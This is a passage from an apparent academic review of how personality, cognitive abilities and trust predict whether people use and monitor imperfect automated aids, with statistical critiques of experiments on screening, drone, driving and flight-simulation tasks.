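Suppose an experimenter counts a failure as detected only if the operator notices it within ten minutes. An operator who checks every 30 minutes, the best interval in this example, will be scored as detecting one failure in three and will look complacent. One who checks every 15 minutes will be scored as detecting two in three, even though she is checking too often. If the controller failed only once in 40 hours, the best interval would double to an hour, so people who check a more reliable aid less often may be adjusting correctly.

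The best monitoring rate depends on the model used to calculate it as well as on the aid. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a model of a flight simulation in which the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. By this model, people in an earlier experiment whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which does not fit the idea that they had grown complacent.

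When an aid gives a separate verdict on each case, checking is worthwhile if it gains more than it loses on that case. Schuler compared the expected points from checking an alarm with those from obeying or ignoring it without checking. Students in his experiment earned up to five points for a correct answer about a threat and nothing for a wrong one. Someone who always made the better choice without checking would be wrong at most half the time, so a check could gain at most 2.5 points on average. Schuler estimated that each check lost students 3.97 points on the tracking task, so they should never have checked. Depending on the group, they checked between 63 and 85 percent of alarms at the start of the session and still checked between 40 and 65 percent in the last quarter.

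The students monitored too much by this standard, but the standard depends on the estimate that each check lowered the tracking score by 3.97 points. Schuler compared tracking scores on trials with and without a check, and students chose for themselves when to check. If those who were worse at tracking checked more often, some of the difference came from their lack of skill, and checking lowered scores by less than the estimate. The students may also have cared more about finding a threat than about the five points it earned them.

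## Choosing what to measure about the person

Researchers can measure use and monitoring accurately but still fail to predict them if they measure the wrong traits in people. Questionnaires exist for dozens of traits, and each one added to a study raises the chance of a false positive. Szalma (2009), in *Individual differences in human-technology interaction*, argued that human factors researchers had mostly avoided choosing which traits to measure. The field took its methods from experimental psychology, which looks for mechanisms common to everyone. Researchers therefore assumed an average, motivated operator and treated variation between people as error, or at most as differences in skill and experience.

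Szalma wanted researchers to describe the operator in as much detail as the displays and controls. Researchers usually study individual differences to select the right people for a job, but he thought studying them could also make models of performance more accurate and help designers build standard equipment that suits more of its users.

He also wrote that no level of a trait is good or bad in general. Extraverts tend to adapt better to time pressure and divided attention, while introverts tend to adapt better to long, quiet watching. Anxious people are badly suited to time pressure but more sensitive to possible threats. If he is right, nobody can list the useful traits without knowing the task, a conclusion close to the weak form of Drzakowski's claim.

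### Four kinds of measure

| Kind of measure | Example at a checkpoint | Would a different detector change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable trait | Conscientiousness | No |
| Ability | Accuracy at reading X-ray images without help | No |
| Experience | Months of work as a screener | No |
| Attitude to one aid | Trust in this detector | Yes |

Some measures, such as self-efficacy, fall between these kinds. Self-efficacy concerns the task rather than the aid, but it is less stable than a trait, since Drzakowski shifted it with one false practice score. How people use an aid can also change it. In an experiment described below, the people who checked an aid most finished with the most confidence in their own ability, perhaps because they had done more of the work themselves.

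Video-game experience is another unclear case. Brady, Shermadou and colleagues (2020) combined a set of studies for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction*, and found that video-game experience was associated with better performance. But hours of play could reflect ability, interest or calmness under stress. They cite an earlier meta-analysis that found no evidence that playing games improves cognitive ability.

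### Trust as a product of the machine

People report their own trust in questionnaires, but counting all of trust as a person factor attributes some of the machine's influence to the person. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treated the context and the automation's characteristics, along with people's own thinking, as influences on whether trust is appropriate.

Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Half of a group of screeners have a good detector. On average they rate their trust in it at 70 out of 100 and use it on 60 percent of bags. The other half have a poor detector, with averages of 40 for trust and 30 percent for use. Within each half, trust has a standard deviation of 15 and use has one of 20, but the two are unrelated. Each half's averages lie 15 points from the overall averages, so for everyone together

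r = (15 × 15) / √[(15² + 15²) × (15² + 20²)] = 225 / √(450 × 625) ≈ .42.

Trust then seems to explain about 18 percent of the variation in use (.42 squared). But all of that comes from differences between the detectors, because trust doesn't predict use among people with the same detector.

Measuring trust before the task does not fully solve this. Drzakowski's students first rated their trust after she had told them how accurate and reliable their detector was, so even those ratings reflected information about the machine. To measure only the person's contribution, a researcher has to ask about trust before describing the aid, or compare people who received the same description.

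In *Not All Trust Is Created Equal* (2008), Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen tried to separate dispositional trust, which people bring with them, from history-based trust, which depends on how an automated aid has behaved. They asked 255 students the same six trust questions at different times in an X-ray screening task. Early answers reflected dispositional trust and later answers reflected history-based trust, and the two sets of answers related differently to other variables.

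Merritt and Ilgen also found that people perceived the same machine differently. These perceptions accounted for 52 percent of the variation in trust beyond what the machine's actual characteristics explained. That figure probably overstates the person's share, because the perceptions and the trust ratings came from the same people answering similar questions.

A model in Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, expresses the same division in an equation. After an aid has been right s times and wrong f times, a person's predicted trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

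trust = (a + s × u) / (a + s × u + b + f × v).

The starting values a and b stand for the person's earlier good and bad experience of automation. The weights u and v set how much each success and each failure counts for that person. Before the person has any experience with the aid, trust is a / (a + b).

Chung and Yang fitted the model to 130 people who did the drone task that Schuler also used, and sorted them into three groups. In the largest group, the average values were about 232 for a, 128 for b, 2.2 for u and 1.9 for v. With those values, trust starts at .64 and rises only to .66 after 66 successes and 34 failures. With the average values for a group they called disbelievers, trust starts at .18 and ends at .15.

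This suggests that much of the difference between people was there from the start. However, it is not independent evidence, because Chung and Yang estimated the starting values from ratings people gave during the task and used average trust as one of the two measures for forming the groups.

An attitude may also influence behaviour less over time. When Merritt and colleagues gave people advice from both an automated aid and a supposed human, those who liked the aid more than the human shifted their reliance towards it during the first half of the task. Later in the task, neither relative liking nor relative trust was significantly related to reliance. An attitude measured only at the start may therefore predict reliance better in early sessions than in later ones.

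### Questionnaires about automation in general

A person's general attitude to automation is more like a trait than their trust in a particular aid is. The oldest widely used questionnaire for measuring these attitudes is the complacency-potential rating scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about familiar machines, such as cash dispensers and automatic landing systems.

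The scale's name suggests a tendency to neglect checking, but many of its statements concern whether machines are safe and dependable. Researchers have therefore used it differently. Drzakowski treated the score as a possible cause of use and monitoring, while Hass (2019), in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, tested whether personality predicted a trust score from the same scale.

In 2019, Stephanie Merritt and six co-authors published a revised questionnaire with ten new statements. Answers from 475 online respondents fell into two sets, one about using automation to lighten one's workload and the other about monitoring it. In a first test, only the monitoring set was related to how complacent respondents said they would be in imagined scenarios. The survey did not measure how well anyone monitored a real aid. The two sets roughly match the decisions to use automation and to monitor it, so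 a combined score could hide the same opposing effects as a combined measure of reliance.

The perfect-automation schema consists of two kinds of belief about how automated systems work. High expectations are beliefs that automation performs almost perfectly. All-or-none thinking is the belief that a system either works perfectly or is useless, as in "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken". Someone with high expectations should trust a new aid, and someone with all-or-none beliefs should lose trust sharply after its first mistake.

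The evidence is better for high expectations than for all-or-none thinking. Brady and colleagues found that high expectations were moderately related to trust, while all-or-none thinking was almost unrelated to it. In one study they describe, only high expectations predicted fighter pilots' trust in a system that prevents collisions with the ground. All-or-none thinking may still matter after errors, and an average taken over different times could miss that effect. The questions used to measure it may also be poor. Brady and colleagues warn that their estimates for both parts came from studies by the same researchers.

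### What the 2020 meta-analysis found

Brady and colleagues wanted to know which aptitudes the Air Force should look for in people who work with autonomous systems. Individual experiments were small and their results conflicted, so the team averaged correlations across studies, weighting each study by its number of participants. A correlation of .30 among 100 people and one of zero among 50 would average .20. Performance counted as performance with automation only if an automated system was helping the participants, so flying a drone by remote control did not qualify.

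Spatial ability had the strongest relation with performance, at .52. The average relation for extraversion was close to zero, with a 95 percent interval from −.44 to .36. The next table gives four measures for which the researchers reported averages on three kinds of outcome.

| Person measure | Performance with automation | Monitoring tasks | Multitasking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | .43 | .31 | .27 |
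| Attentional control (self-rated) | .33 | .28 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .19 | −.07 |
| Neuroticism | −.17 | −.15 | −.16 |

None of these outcomes measures whether people decide to use an aid. A screener who reads images well will score higher with or without a detector, and may switch it on less because she needs it less. Ability could therefore correlate strongly and positively with performance but negatively with use. The monitoring column doesn't quite measure the decision to monitor an aid either, because it includes vigilance tests, in which people watch for rare signals and may have no aid to check.

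The averages for personality probably understate the true relations. Many of the studies used very short questionnaires, some with only ten questions for five traits, and often did not report how reliable they were. Unreliable measures shrink a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trait measure × reliability of outcome measure).

If two measures have reliabilities of .60 and .70, a true correlation of .25 would appear as .16. A reliable test of spatial ability will therefore look more useful than an unreliable personality questionnaire, even if the underlying effects are equal.

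The average correlation between boredom proneness and performance is hard to interpret. It was positive (.31), which would mean that easily bored people did better. But Brady and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of staying attentive during long periods of monitoring, which fits a negative correlation. The positive sign may be a mistake, or it may depend on how they scored boredom proneness.

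### The averages and the 2005 results

Drzakowski suggested that the task or situation might have hidden the effects of personality. The meta-analysis shows how large an effect she could have expected without such a moderator.

Conscientiousness had an average correlation of .19 with performance on monitoring tasks. In her experiment, the 95 percent interval for the correlation between conscientiousness and correct disagreement ran from −.15 to .21, which includes .19. Her result is therefore compatible with an effect of ordinary size that is constant across tasks.

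The comparison is closer for extraversion, which had an average correlation of −.15 on monitoring tasks. That is just inside her interval for use (−.15 to .19) but just outside her interval for correct disagreement (−.14 to .21), the more relevant outcome. Such a small difference is weak evidence of a moderator, because the average has its own margin of error and correct disagreement measures monitoring only roughly, which would pull any correlation towards zero.

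Her exploratory result for conscientiousness and points is more surprising. They correlated at −.15 (interval −.27 to −.03), whereas the meta-analysis gives an average correlation of .26 between conscientiousness and performance with automation (interval .08 to .42). The intervals don't overlap, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Her time penalty, the questionnaires and the participants could all have contributed.

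The change of sign for conscientiousness in the table also suggests a moderator. More conscientious people were better at monitoring but slightly worse at multitasking, and every multitasking study reported a negative correlation. Brady and colleagues suggest that attention to detail helps people watch one thing but hinders them when they have to watch several. They cite a 2017 dissertation by Lin on operating drones, which is especially relevant because it measured reliance. Under high workload, more conscientious people relied less on automation and also performed worse.

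These patterns are better evidence for a moderator than a correlation near zero is, but they compare different studies, which also differed in people and measures. The multitasking correlation of −.07 is also small, corresponding to about half a percent of the variation in performance. Brady and colleagues had too few studies of personality and automation to test for moderators, so the wide interval for extraversion could reflect either real differences in its effects between tasks or a shortage of data.

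### When traits predict trust but not use

In several studies, personality was related to what people said about an aid but not to how they used it. Hass had people make medical screening decisions with an automated aid available. Her questionnaires included measures of personality, risk-taking, desire for control and general self-efficacy. These characteristics predicted trust attitudes but did not significantly predict use of the aid.

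Some of her measures of trust were general, including a questionnaire on the propensity to trust. A correlation between personality and general trust shows that two descriptions of the same person agree, which is much easier to achieve than predicting whether that person will switch on a particular aid.

This pattern is also likely because, if a trait affects use only by changing trust, its correlation with use is roughly its correlation with trust multiplied by trust's correlation with use. In Drzakowski's data, complacency potential had a correlation of .23 with trust before the task, and that trust had a correlation of .30 with use, which gives a product of about .07. A study would need around 1,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small. A null result for use in a much smaller study therefore doesn't show that the trait has no influence.

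Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, measured traits, trust in automation and behaviour separately. Thirty young men answered questionnaires and then used a driving simulator in fully automated, manual and semi-automated modes, in that order. In the semi-automated mode, they had to watch the system and brake if it failed. The researchers tracked their gaze and measured how well they told real hazards from harmless events and how quickly they braked.

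Trust in automation, measured before driving, was not significantly related to how any of these changed between the fully automated and semi-automated modes. But with 30 people, only correlations above about .36 reach significance, so the study could easily have missed moderate ones.

Drivers who were more trusting of other people trusted the automation less (r = −.42). Their reactions also slowed more in the semi-automated mode, compared with manual driving (r = .39). Tang and colleagues call this "social complacency", meaning that people used to relying on others may come to rely on the machine without realising it.

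The explanation is speculative. A complacent driver would be expected to look less at the instruments, but trust in other people was almost unrelated to the change in gaze between the two automated modes (r = −.10). The correlation with reaction time was one of 66 between the study's measures, and about three of those would be significant by chance even if none of the measures were related. The researchers did not test the finding on new drivers.

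### Predicting from personal characteristics alone

A prediction has to work on people whose data were not used to create it, because a researcher with enough questionnaires can seem to predict almost anything. If k measures have no real relation to an outcome, a regression using all of them will predict nothing about new people, but it will still explain, on average, a share k / (n − 1) of the outcome's variation among the n people used to fit it. With 28 such measures, that share is 55 percent (28/51) for 52 people and 22 percent for 130.

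The first pair of numbers comes from *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction*, an exploratory study of 52 students doing the drone task. The researchers looked for relations between 28 characteristics and several behaviours, including checking the images and following alarms or silences without checking, rather than putting everything into one regression. People were less likely to follow the aid's silences without checking if they took more risks, tended to avoid decisions or tended to depend on others' advice. No characteristic was related to following alarms.

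The researchers related 28 characteristics to the five behaviours they defined, which makes 140 tests, so about seven would be significant by chance. They report four significant relations. They describe one of these, between rational decision-making and blind acceptance of silences, as positive, but the coefficient they give is negative. They had no second group of people to test the findings on, and they advise caution because the sample was small.

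Chung and Yang came closer to a real test. They measured 28 characteristics of 130 participants before the task and asked for a trust rating after each of 100 trials. Among the largest group, 91 people, trust followed their model fairly closely. The 25 "disbelievers" had low trust throughout, and the trust of the other 14, the "oscillators", swung widely.

Disbelievers checked the images on 78 percent of trials, compared with 51 percent in the largest group. The groups also differed significantly on seven of the 28 characteristics, while chance alone would produce one or two such differences. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation and tended to be more neurotic. Oscillators were more extraverted than disbelievers.

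Chung and Yang then trained a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict each person's group from the seven characteristics. They set aside a fifth of the participants for testing and report an accuracy of 70.0 percent. But assigning all 130 participants to the largest group, which had 91 members, would give the same accuracy.

The reported accuracy also doesn't fit a test on new people. A fifth of the 130 people is 26, and no whole number correct out of 26 gives 70.0 percent, since 18 gives 69.2 and 19 gives 73.1. The published figures do fit the whole sample, most of which would have been in the training data. The tree reportedly identified 88 percent of disbelievers and all the oscillators, which would be 22 of 25 and 14 of 14. If it also identified 55 people in the largest group, it would have classified 91 of 130 correctly, or exactly 70.0 percent.

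If that reconstruction is right, the tree was good at finding the two unusual groups but put 36 ordinary people into them. Chung and Yang also chose the seven characteristics using all 130 people, so even the 26 they set aside had influenced the model. Other researchers can test these seven characteristics, but the results do not show that the tree can predict the pattern of trust of someone new.

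### Choosing a short list

Szalma proposed a "person analysis" to accompany the task analysis that designers already do. It would establish which traits and temporary states matter for a particular system, how their effects vary with the task and environment, and how they combine. He acknowledged that too little was known to do this completely.

In a study of an optional detector at a checkpoint, each screener's accuracy without the detector is a reasonable first measure, because the benefit of using it depends on how well she would do alone. Experience is also easy to record. Conscientiousness is worth measuring, with a full-length questionnaire, if the study varies the length or number of tasks. The 2019 monitoring questions are more promising than a general complacency score for predicting checks, because they are directly about monitoring. Trust in the detector also belongs in the study,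 but as a joint product of the person and the machine.

People may also differ in how much their trust changes when an aid gets better or worse, which a single rating of trust can't show. Measuring this difference requires an aid whose capabilities change. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) used a baggage-screening task with 225 people to study whether those who expect automation to be trustworthy adjust their trust more accurately.

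## Specifying the machine, and how it changes the effect of the person

A trait that predicts how people treat one aid may not predict how they treat another, so a forecast needs to describe the aid as precisely as it describes the person. "Eighty percent reliable" is too vague, because it could describe a detector whose errors are all missed weapons, one whose errors are all false alarms, or one that makes most of its errors in the last ten minutes. The table lists five properties to specify before a study starts, with invented details for a baggage detector.

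| Property | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, with people's accuracy when they work alone | In 1,000 bags: 255 hits, 45 misses, 105 false alarms, 595 correct rejections; screeners alone are right on 80% |
| Kind of error | The share of real problems missed and the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm | 15% of weapons missed; alarms on 15% of harmless bags |
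| Change over time | Accuracy in each part of the session | 90% in the first half, 80% in the second |
| Share of the task | The steps the aid performs, and whether people can overrule it | Gives a verdict, which the screener can reject |
| Explanation | Exactly what the aid displays about its reasoning | Outlines the suspicious object |

### Describing the aid

Researchers define accuracy in different ways. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, with a program recommending one. The researchers called the program 65 percent reliable in one condition and 90 percent in another. But they counted a recommendation as reliable only if the information behind it was also correct, so the program could pick the better vehicle more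 often than that. They also told the first group that the program was "only reasonably reliable" and the second that it was "highly reliable". Studies should report such descriptions too, because people may respond to them as well as to the errors they see.

People's accuracy without an aid determines how much they can gain from it. *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) cites a review by Wickens and Dixon, which found that an aid was worse than none when its accuracy was below about 70 percent. That figure is an average across studies, so it may be too low for skilled screeners and too high for beginners.

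Some researchers describe the kind of error a machine makes as a ratio of false alarms to misses. The alerting system in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, for example, gave four false alarms for every miss. The error rate must be reported too, because a system that makes 5 errors in 1,000 cases can have the same four-to-one ratio as one that makes 500.

The timing of a machine's errors can affect how much people trust it, even when its average accuracy is the same. Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid*, had people operate a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision-avoidance system. The system's errors occurred either throughout the session, in the first half, or in the second half. People trusted the system less, and thought it less reliable, when its errors were more recent.

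Researchers often describe how much of a task an aid performs by dividing the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid has a higher degree of automation if it performs more of these stages, or later ones. A program that lists the distances between vehicles provides information automation, and one that recommends which vehicle to send provides decision automation. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026) argues that generative AI performs all four stages at once. It warns that researchers established the classic effects of automation with trained operators in limited domains, so those effects may differ for untrained people using a chatbot.

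Transparency is the extent to which an aid displays the reasons for its advice. One model that Gegoff and colleagues used has three levels. At the first level, the aid displays its goals and proposed action. The second level adds its reasoning, and the third adds the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. Researchers who use labels such as "medium" and "high" still need to list what was on the screen. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, people in both conditions saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle, but only those in the high-transparency condition saw how hazards such as thunderstorms had changed each score.

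### Personality and reliability

Szalma argues that no level of a trait is good or bad in general, which implies that a trait's effect should change with the aid and the task. In *Individual Differences in Response to Automation*, Szalma and Taylor (2011) tested this with 161 students, who looked for threats in a simulation of an unmanned ground vehicle. The students watched two or four displays, with an aid that was right 75 or 95 percent of the time. The researchers also examined whether the aid's help matched changes in the demands of the task. They measured neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, the traits of the five-factor model of personality.

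Task demands influenced the results most. The aid's properties did not directly affect workload or stress, but they did have effects in combination with traits and task conditions. More neurotic students performed worse, but only in some conditions. People high in extraversion or agreeableness reported more worry, frustration and avoidance of the problem in some conditions and less in others.

A study that averaged over those conditions could have found no effect of either trait, as in the invented example of conscientiousness and checking. But the design also allows many false positives. Each trait can interact with reliability, matching and number of displays one at a time (three interactions), in pairs (three) or all together (one). Five traits therefore give 35 possible interactions for each outcome, and about two of these would reach significance by chance.

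The experiment measured performance, workload, stress and coping, but not directly either of the decisions Drzakowski studied. A worried operator might check an aid more often because she fears a mistake, or less often because worry distracts her.

### Attention, experience and the kind of error

Chen and Terrence (2009; also published as an Army report) gave 24 students the combined job of a gunner and a robot operator. In each of three 15-minute sessions, a student looked for ten hostile and ten neutral targets around a simulated vehicle while running or watching a robot and answering spoken questions. An aid signalled the direction of hostile targets with icons on the screen and vibrations around the student's waist.

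Half the students had an aid that signalled all ten hostile targets but gave eight false alarms. The other half had an aid that gave no false alarms but signalled only two of the ten targets. Both aids were right on 12 of 20 occasions, or 60 percent. Before the task, the students rated their own attentional control, meaning how well they could focus their attention and switch it between tasks.

Students with low attentional control found more hostile targets when the aid was prone to false alarms, while students with high attentional control found more when it was prone to misses. Chen and Terrence concluded that the low-control group readily followed alarms but relied too much on the aid when it was silent. They thought the high-control group ignored many alarms when the aid was prone to false ones, and kept searching for themselves when it was prone to misses.

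The researchers did not track where the students looked, and the results for students low in attentional control have a simpler explanation. The aid prone to misses left eight of ten targets for the students to find alone, which is harder for people who are bad at dividing their attention. These students could have found fewer targets even if they did not trust the aid's silence at all. Their ratings of trust in the aid also did not differ from the high group's. Skill alone does not as easily explain why students high in attentional control did worse with an aid that signalled every target.

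The experiment was also very small. The published statistics imply that the main analysis divided the 24 students into eight groups by aid, attentional control and spatial ability, an average of three per group. Chen and Terrence report a significant interaction between aid and attentional control on three measures. With their degrees of freedom, an F statistic must reach 4.49 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The values for hostile targets (7.36) and the robot task (4.80) exceed that threshold, but the value for neutral targets (3.60) does not.

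Sanchez compared the effects of false alarms and misses, and compared people by age and experience. He recorded when people pressed the space bar, which he treated as a sign that they were not relying on the system. People developed different habits depending on the kind of error, and their habits when the alarm sounded differed from those when it was silent. Older adults also adjusted to the aid's behaviour, but took longer. In a short experiment, researchers could mistake this slower adjustment for a lasting difference in reliance.

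People who had operated farm vehicles relied on the alarms less than people who had not. Experience may have made them more confident in their own judgement or taught them that such alarms are often wrong. Sanchez could not choose who had experience, so other differences between the groups could also explain the result.

### Memory and the share of the task

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. In Rovira, Pak and McLaughlin's *Effects of individual differences in working memory on performance and trust* (2016), the effect of working memory depended on the degree of automation and whether the aid was correct. An aid that performed more of the task helped more when it was correct and did more harm when it was incorrect, especially for people with lower working memory. These people also trusted the automation more.

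This is a three-way interaction between one person factor and two machine factors. A possible explanation is that people don't have to hold all the details in mind when an aid makes the decision. Someone with limited working memory may gain more from this when the aid is right, but find it harder to work out the correct answer when the aid is wrong.

Later work supports part of this pattern. Textor (2023), in *The Role of Attention Control in Automation Performance*, found that people with better working memory made more accurate decisions when the aid supplied information, but not when it recommended a decision. In Textor, Pak and colleagues' *A New Look at the Relationship Between Individual Differences in Cognitive Abilities* (2026), people did a targeting task manually, with information automation, or with decision automation. Decision automation supported working memory only when it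 was reliable.

Draheim, Pak and colleagues (2022), in *The role of attention control in complex real-world tasks*, argued that the ability to control attention often predicts behaviour better than working memory does. In most conditions of Textor's second study, attention control improved predictions of accuracy beyond those based on working memory. In Textor's first study, decision automation gave extra help to people with poor attention control, while in the 2026 article, attention control predicted performance at every level of automation. These two findings are compatible if decision automation narrows the performance gap between people with good and poor attention control without closing it.

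In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012) also expected differences between people to matter mainly when the aid was wrong. They studied a gene that affects the balance of two brain chemicals involved in working memory. From 795 people, they selected 50 with variants linked to low activity of the enzyme the gene produces and 50 with variants linked to high activity. Participants chose which friendly unit should engage which enemy, first alone, then with an aid that was always right, and finally with one that was right 80 percent of the time.

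The groups were about equally accurate alone (84 and 83 percent) and with the perfect aid (both 94 percent). With the imperfect aid, the low-activity group was right on 89.9 percent of trials and the high-activity group on 87.6 percent. This small difference came from the trials with wrong advice, because the groups did not differ significantly when the advice was right. If a is the aid's accuracy, then

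overall gap = a × (gap when the aid is right) + (1 − a) × (gap when the aid is wrong).

With an overall gap of 2.3 points, an aid that is right 80 percent of the time and no gap on correct advice, the gap on wrong advice is 2.3 / .20, or about 11.5 points. If that gap stayed the same with an aid that was right 95 percent of the time, the overall gap would be about 0.6 points. A study of a very accurate aid could therefore miss a difference between people that is large when the aid is wrong.

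The low-activity group also clicked more often on a button that displayed the distances behind each recommendation, which is a direct measure of monitoring. But associations between single genes and complex behaviour have often failed to replicate. Selecting people from the two genetic extremes also exaggerates the gene's importance in the general population.

The share of the task an aid performs may also change which people choose to use it. In Pak, McLaughlin and colleagues' *When do students seek AI help?* (2026), 398 undergraduates answered 30 quiz questions. For each question, they could work alone, consult a chatbot or rely on a complete answer written by AI. Students with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, consulted the chatbot more but relied on complete answers less. When the AI was moderately reliable, stable differences between students accounted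 for 41 percent of the variation in chatbot use and 48 percent of the variation in reliance on complete answers.

### How well the interactions hold up

Parasuraman and colleagues made the clearest prediction, naming the group that would do better and the trials on which it would do so. Chen and Terrence suspected that individual differences might explain conflicting earlier findings on misses and false alarms, but did not predict which students would do worse with which aid. Sanchez explored farm experience as an additional question. Szalma and Taylor described their study as the first investigation of how the five traits relate to people's response to automation. An interaction that was not predicted can be real, but it needs replication more than a predicted one does.

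Reading only the significant results makes interactions seem more common than they are, because many interactions could have reached significance. Chen and Terrence had two abilities and four measures of performance, which gives eight possible interactions between ability and aid. Only two of those they report pass the usual threshold. Szalma and Taylor's design allows 140 interactions involving a trait, even with just one measure for each of its four kinds of outcome.

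Of these person factors, working memory comes closest to having been replicated. The experiments by Rovira and colleagues and by Textor and colleagues both suggest that its importance depends on how much of the task the aid performs and whether the aid is right. But Pak and McLaughlin worked on both articles, so the two sets of results are not fully independent. The crossover that Chen and Terrence found needs an independent test with many more than 24 people.

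Together, these experiments make it plausible that the effects of some abilities depend on the machine. They provide much less evidence that the effects of personality on use or monitoring also depend on it. Most of the experiments measured accuracy, workload or trust, and the strongest results are for abilities, not the traits that predicted neither decision in Drzakowski's experiment.

### Changing accuracy and explained advice

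In Ku, McLaughlin and colleagues' *Cognitive abilities and trust calibration* (2027), 111 people did arithmetic while monitoring an automated memory aid whose accuracy fell from 100 to 65 percent and then returned to 100. Trust fell by similar amounts in people of all abilities, but recovered more in those with better working memory and higher fluid intelligence. The experiment would not have found this difference if it had ended while the aid was failing.

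The result for working memory is uncertain. Ku's (2024) thesis on the same question, *The Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory*, found that fluid intelligence predicted the recovery of trust but working memory did not. The working memory result either depends on the analysis, if the thesis and the article used the same participants, or appeared in only one of two samples, if they did not. Fluid intelligence is the more consistent predictor, though only of trust, which can recover without any change in how often people check an aid.

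Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, examined how people's confidence in their own ability at the task was related to their trust in an aid as its accuracy rose or fell. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) describes a study of whether people who are better at multitasking gain or lose more from imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control.

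Gegoff and colleagues did not test any person factor, but their experiment shows how two properties of a machine can interact. People scored a "hit" when they accepted a correct recommendation and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. With medium transparency, they scored far fewer hits when the program was 65 percent reliable than when it was 90 percent reliable, but with high transparency the difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that explanations prevented the disuse of a less reliable aid. However, fewer hits do not necessarily mean that people rejected more good advice, because someone who accepted good advice but misjudged the information did not score a hit either.

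Their evidence on misuse is weaker. With high transparency, people correctly rejected 76 percent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable program and 65 percent from the more reliable one. This difference was significant, but the difference with medium transparency was not. The direct test of whether transparency changed the effect of reliability was also not significant (p = .12). The more reliable program gave each person at most 12 wrong recommendations in 120 missions, too few to measure their rejection rate precisely.

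Hit rates varied less between people with high transparency (a standard deviation of 6 percentage points) than with medium transparency (11 points). Explanations may have most helped the people who would otherwise have struggled, which would make ability less important. The spread could also have narrowed because the average hit rate with high transparency was 94 percent, so close to the maximum that scores had little room to differ. Measuring working memory in both conditions, on missions hard enough to keep scores well below 100 percent, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

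## Specifying the task and the situation

Most experiments on machine factors keep the work the same throughout, although Szalma and Taylor also varied the number of displays. Changing the task (its difficulty, its length, the number of jobs and the consequences of errors) or the situation (time pressure, distraction, accountability and incentives) might affect how people use or monitor an aid and how much their personality matters.

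### Several tasks at once

The best-known evidence on the number of tasks comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people operated a flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The program missed some malfunctions, which people had to catch themselves. Its accuracy either stayed constant or switched between low and high every ten minutes.

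After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at detecting the program's failures when its accuracy stayed constant than when it changed. But when monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early version of the experiment with 24 people. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. The steady program caught 14 of them for half of its users and 9 for the other half, while the changing program alternated between these two levels. After the fourth block, people with the changing program detected more than 80 percent of the malfunctions it missed, but detection stayed low among people with the steady program.

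Frequent failures alone did not make people watch the gauges. Users of the poorer steady program had seven failures to catch in every block and users of the better one had two, but the two groups did not differ significantly. This comparison is weak, however, because each group had only about six people.

The researchers had also told both groups to focus on tracking and fuel while still supervising the program, so this instruction cannot explain the difference between the groups. But it may help explain why people with the steady program caught so few failures, and people given different instructions might have checked more.

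The 1993 results suggest an interaction between a machine factor (whether accuracy is steady) and a task factor (the number of tasks). The size of the interaction is uncertain because people caught nearly every failure when monitoring was their only task. They had little room to improve, so steadiness could not have made much difference to their scores.

Being busy alone does not explain the missed failures. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students track a target, watch gauges and respond to points on a map. Half had an aid that announced all but 6 of 100 events. These students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while students doing the same tasks without the aid missed 0.18 (3 percent). The aided students still gave more correct responses overall (89 against 84 out of 100), because the aid was usually right.

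Automation at work often fails much less than six times an hour. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman studied people who faced only one failure. Those doing all three flight tasks were worse at detecting that failure than at detecting engine malfunctions under manual control. Monitoring can therefore be poor even without a long series of failures.

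Using a single automation failure in a study is realistic, but it makes traits harder to study because each person either catches the failure or doesn't. Suppose people's carefulness in checking follows a bell curve, has a correlation of .20 with a trait, and determines who catches the failure. The correlation between the trait and catching the failure will be about .16 if half the people catch it, and about .12 if nine in ten do.

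Drzakowski's students had one main task for 20 minutes. Even among people with three tasks, the gap between steady and changing automation took about that long to appear. Her experiment therefore lacked both the longer sessions and the multiple tasks with which Parasuraman and colleagues found poor monitoring. This supports her suggestion to use both, but it doesn't show that conscientiousness would matter under those conditions, because longer sessions might make everyone's checking worse by the same amount.

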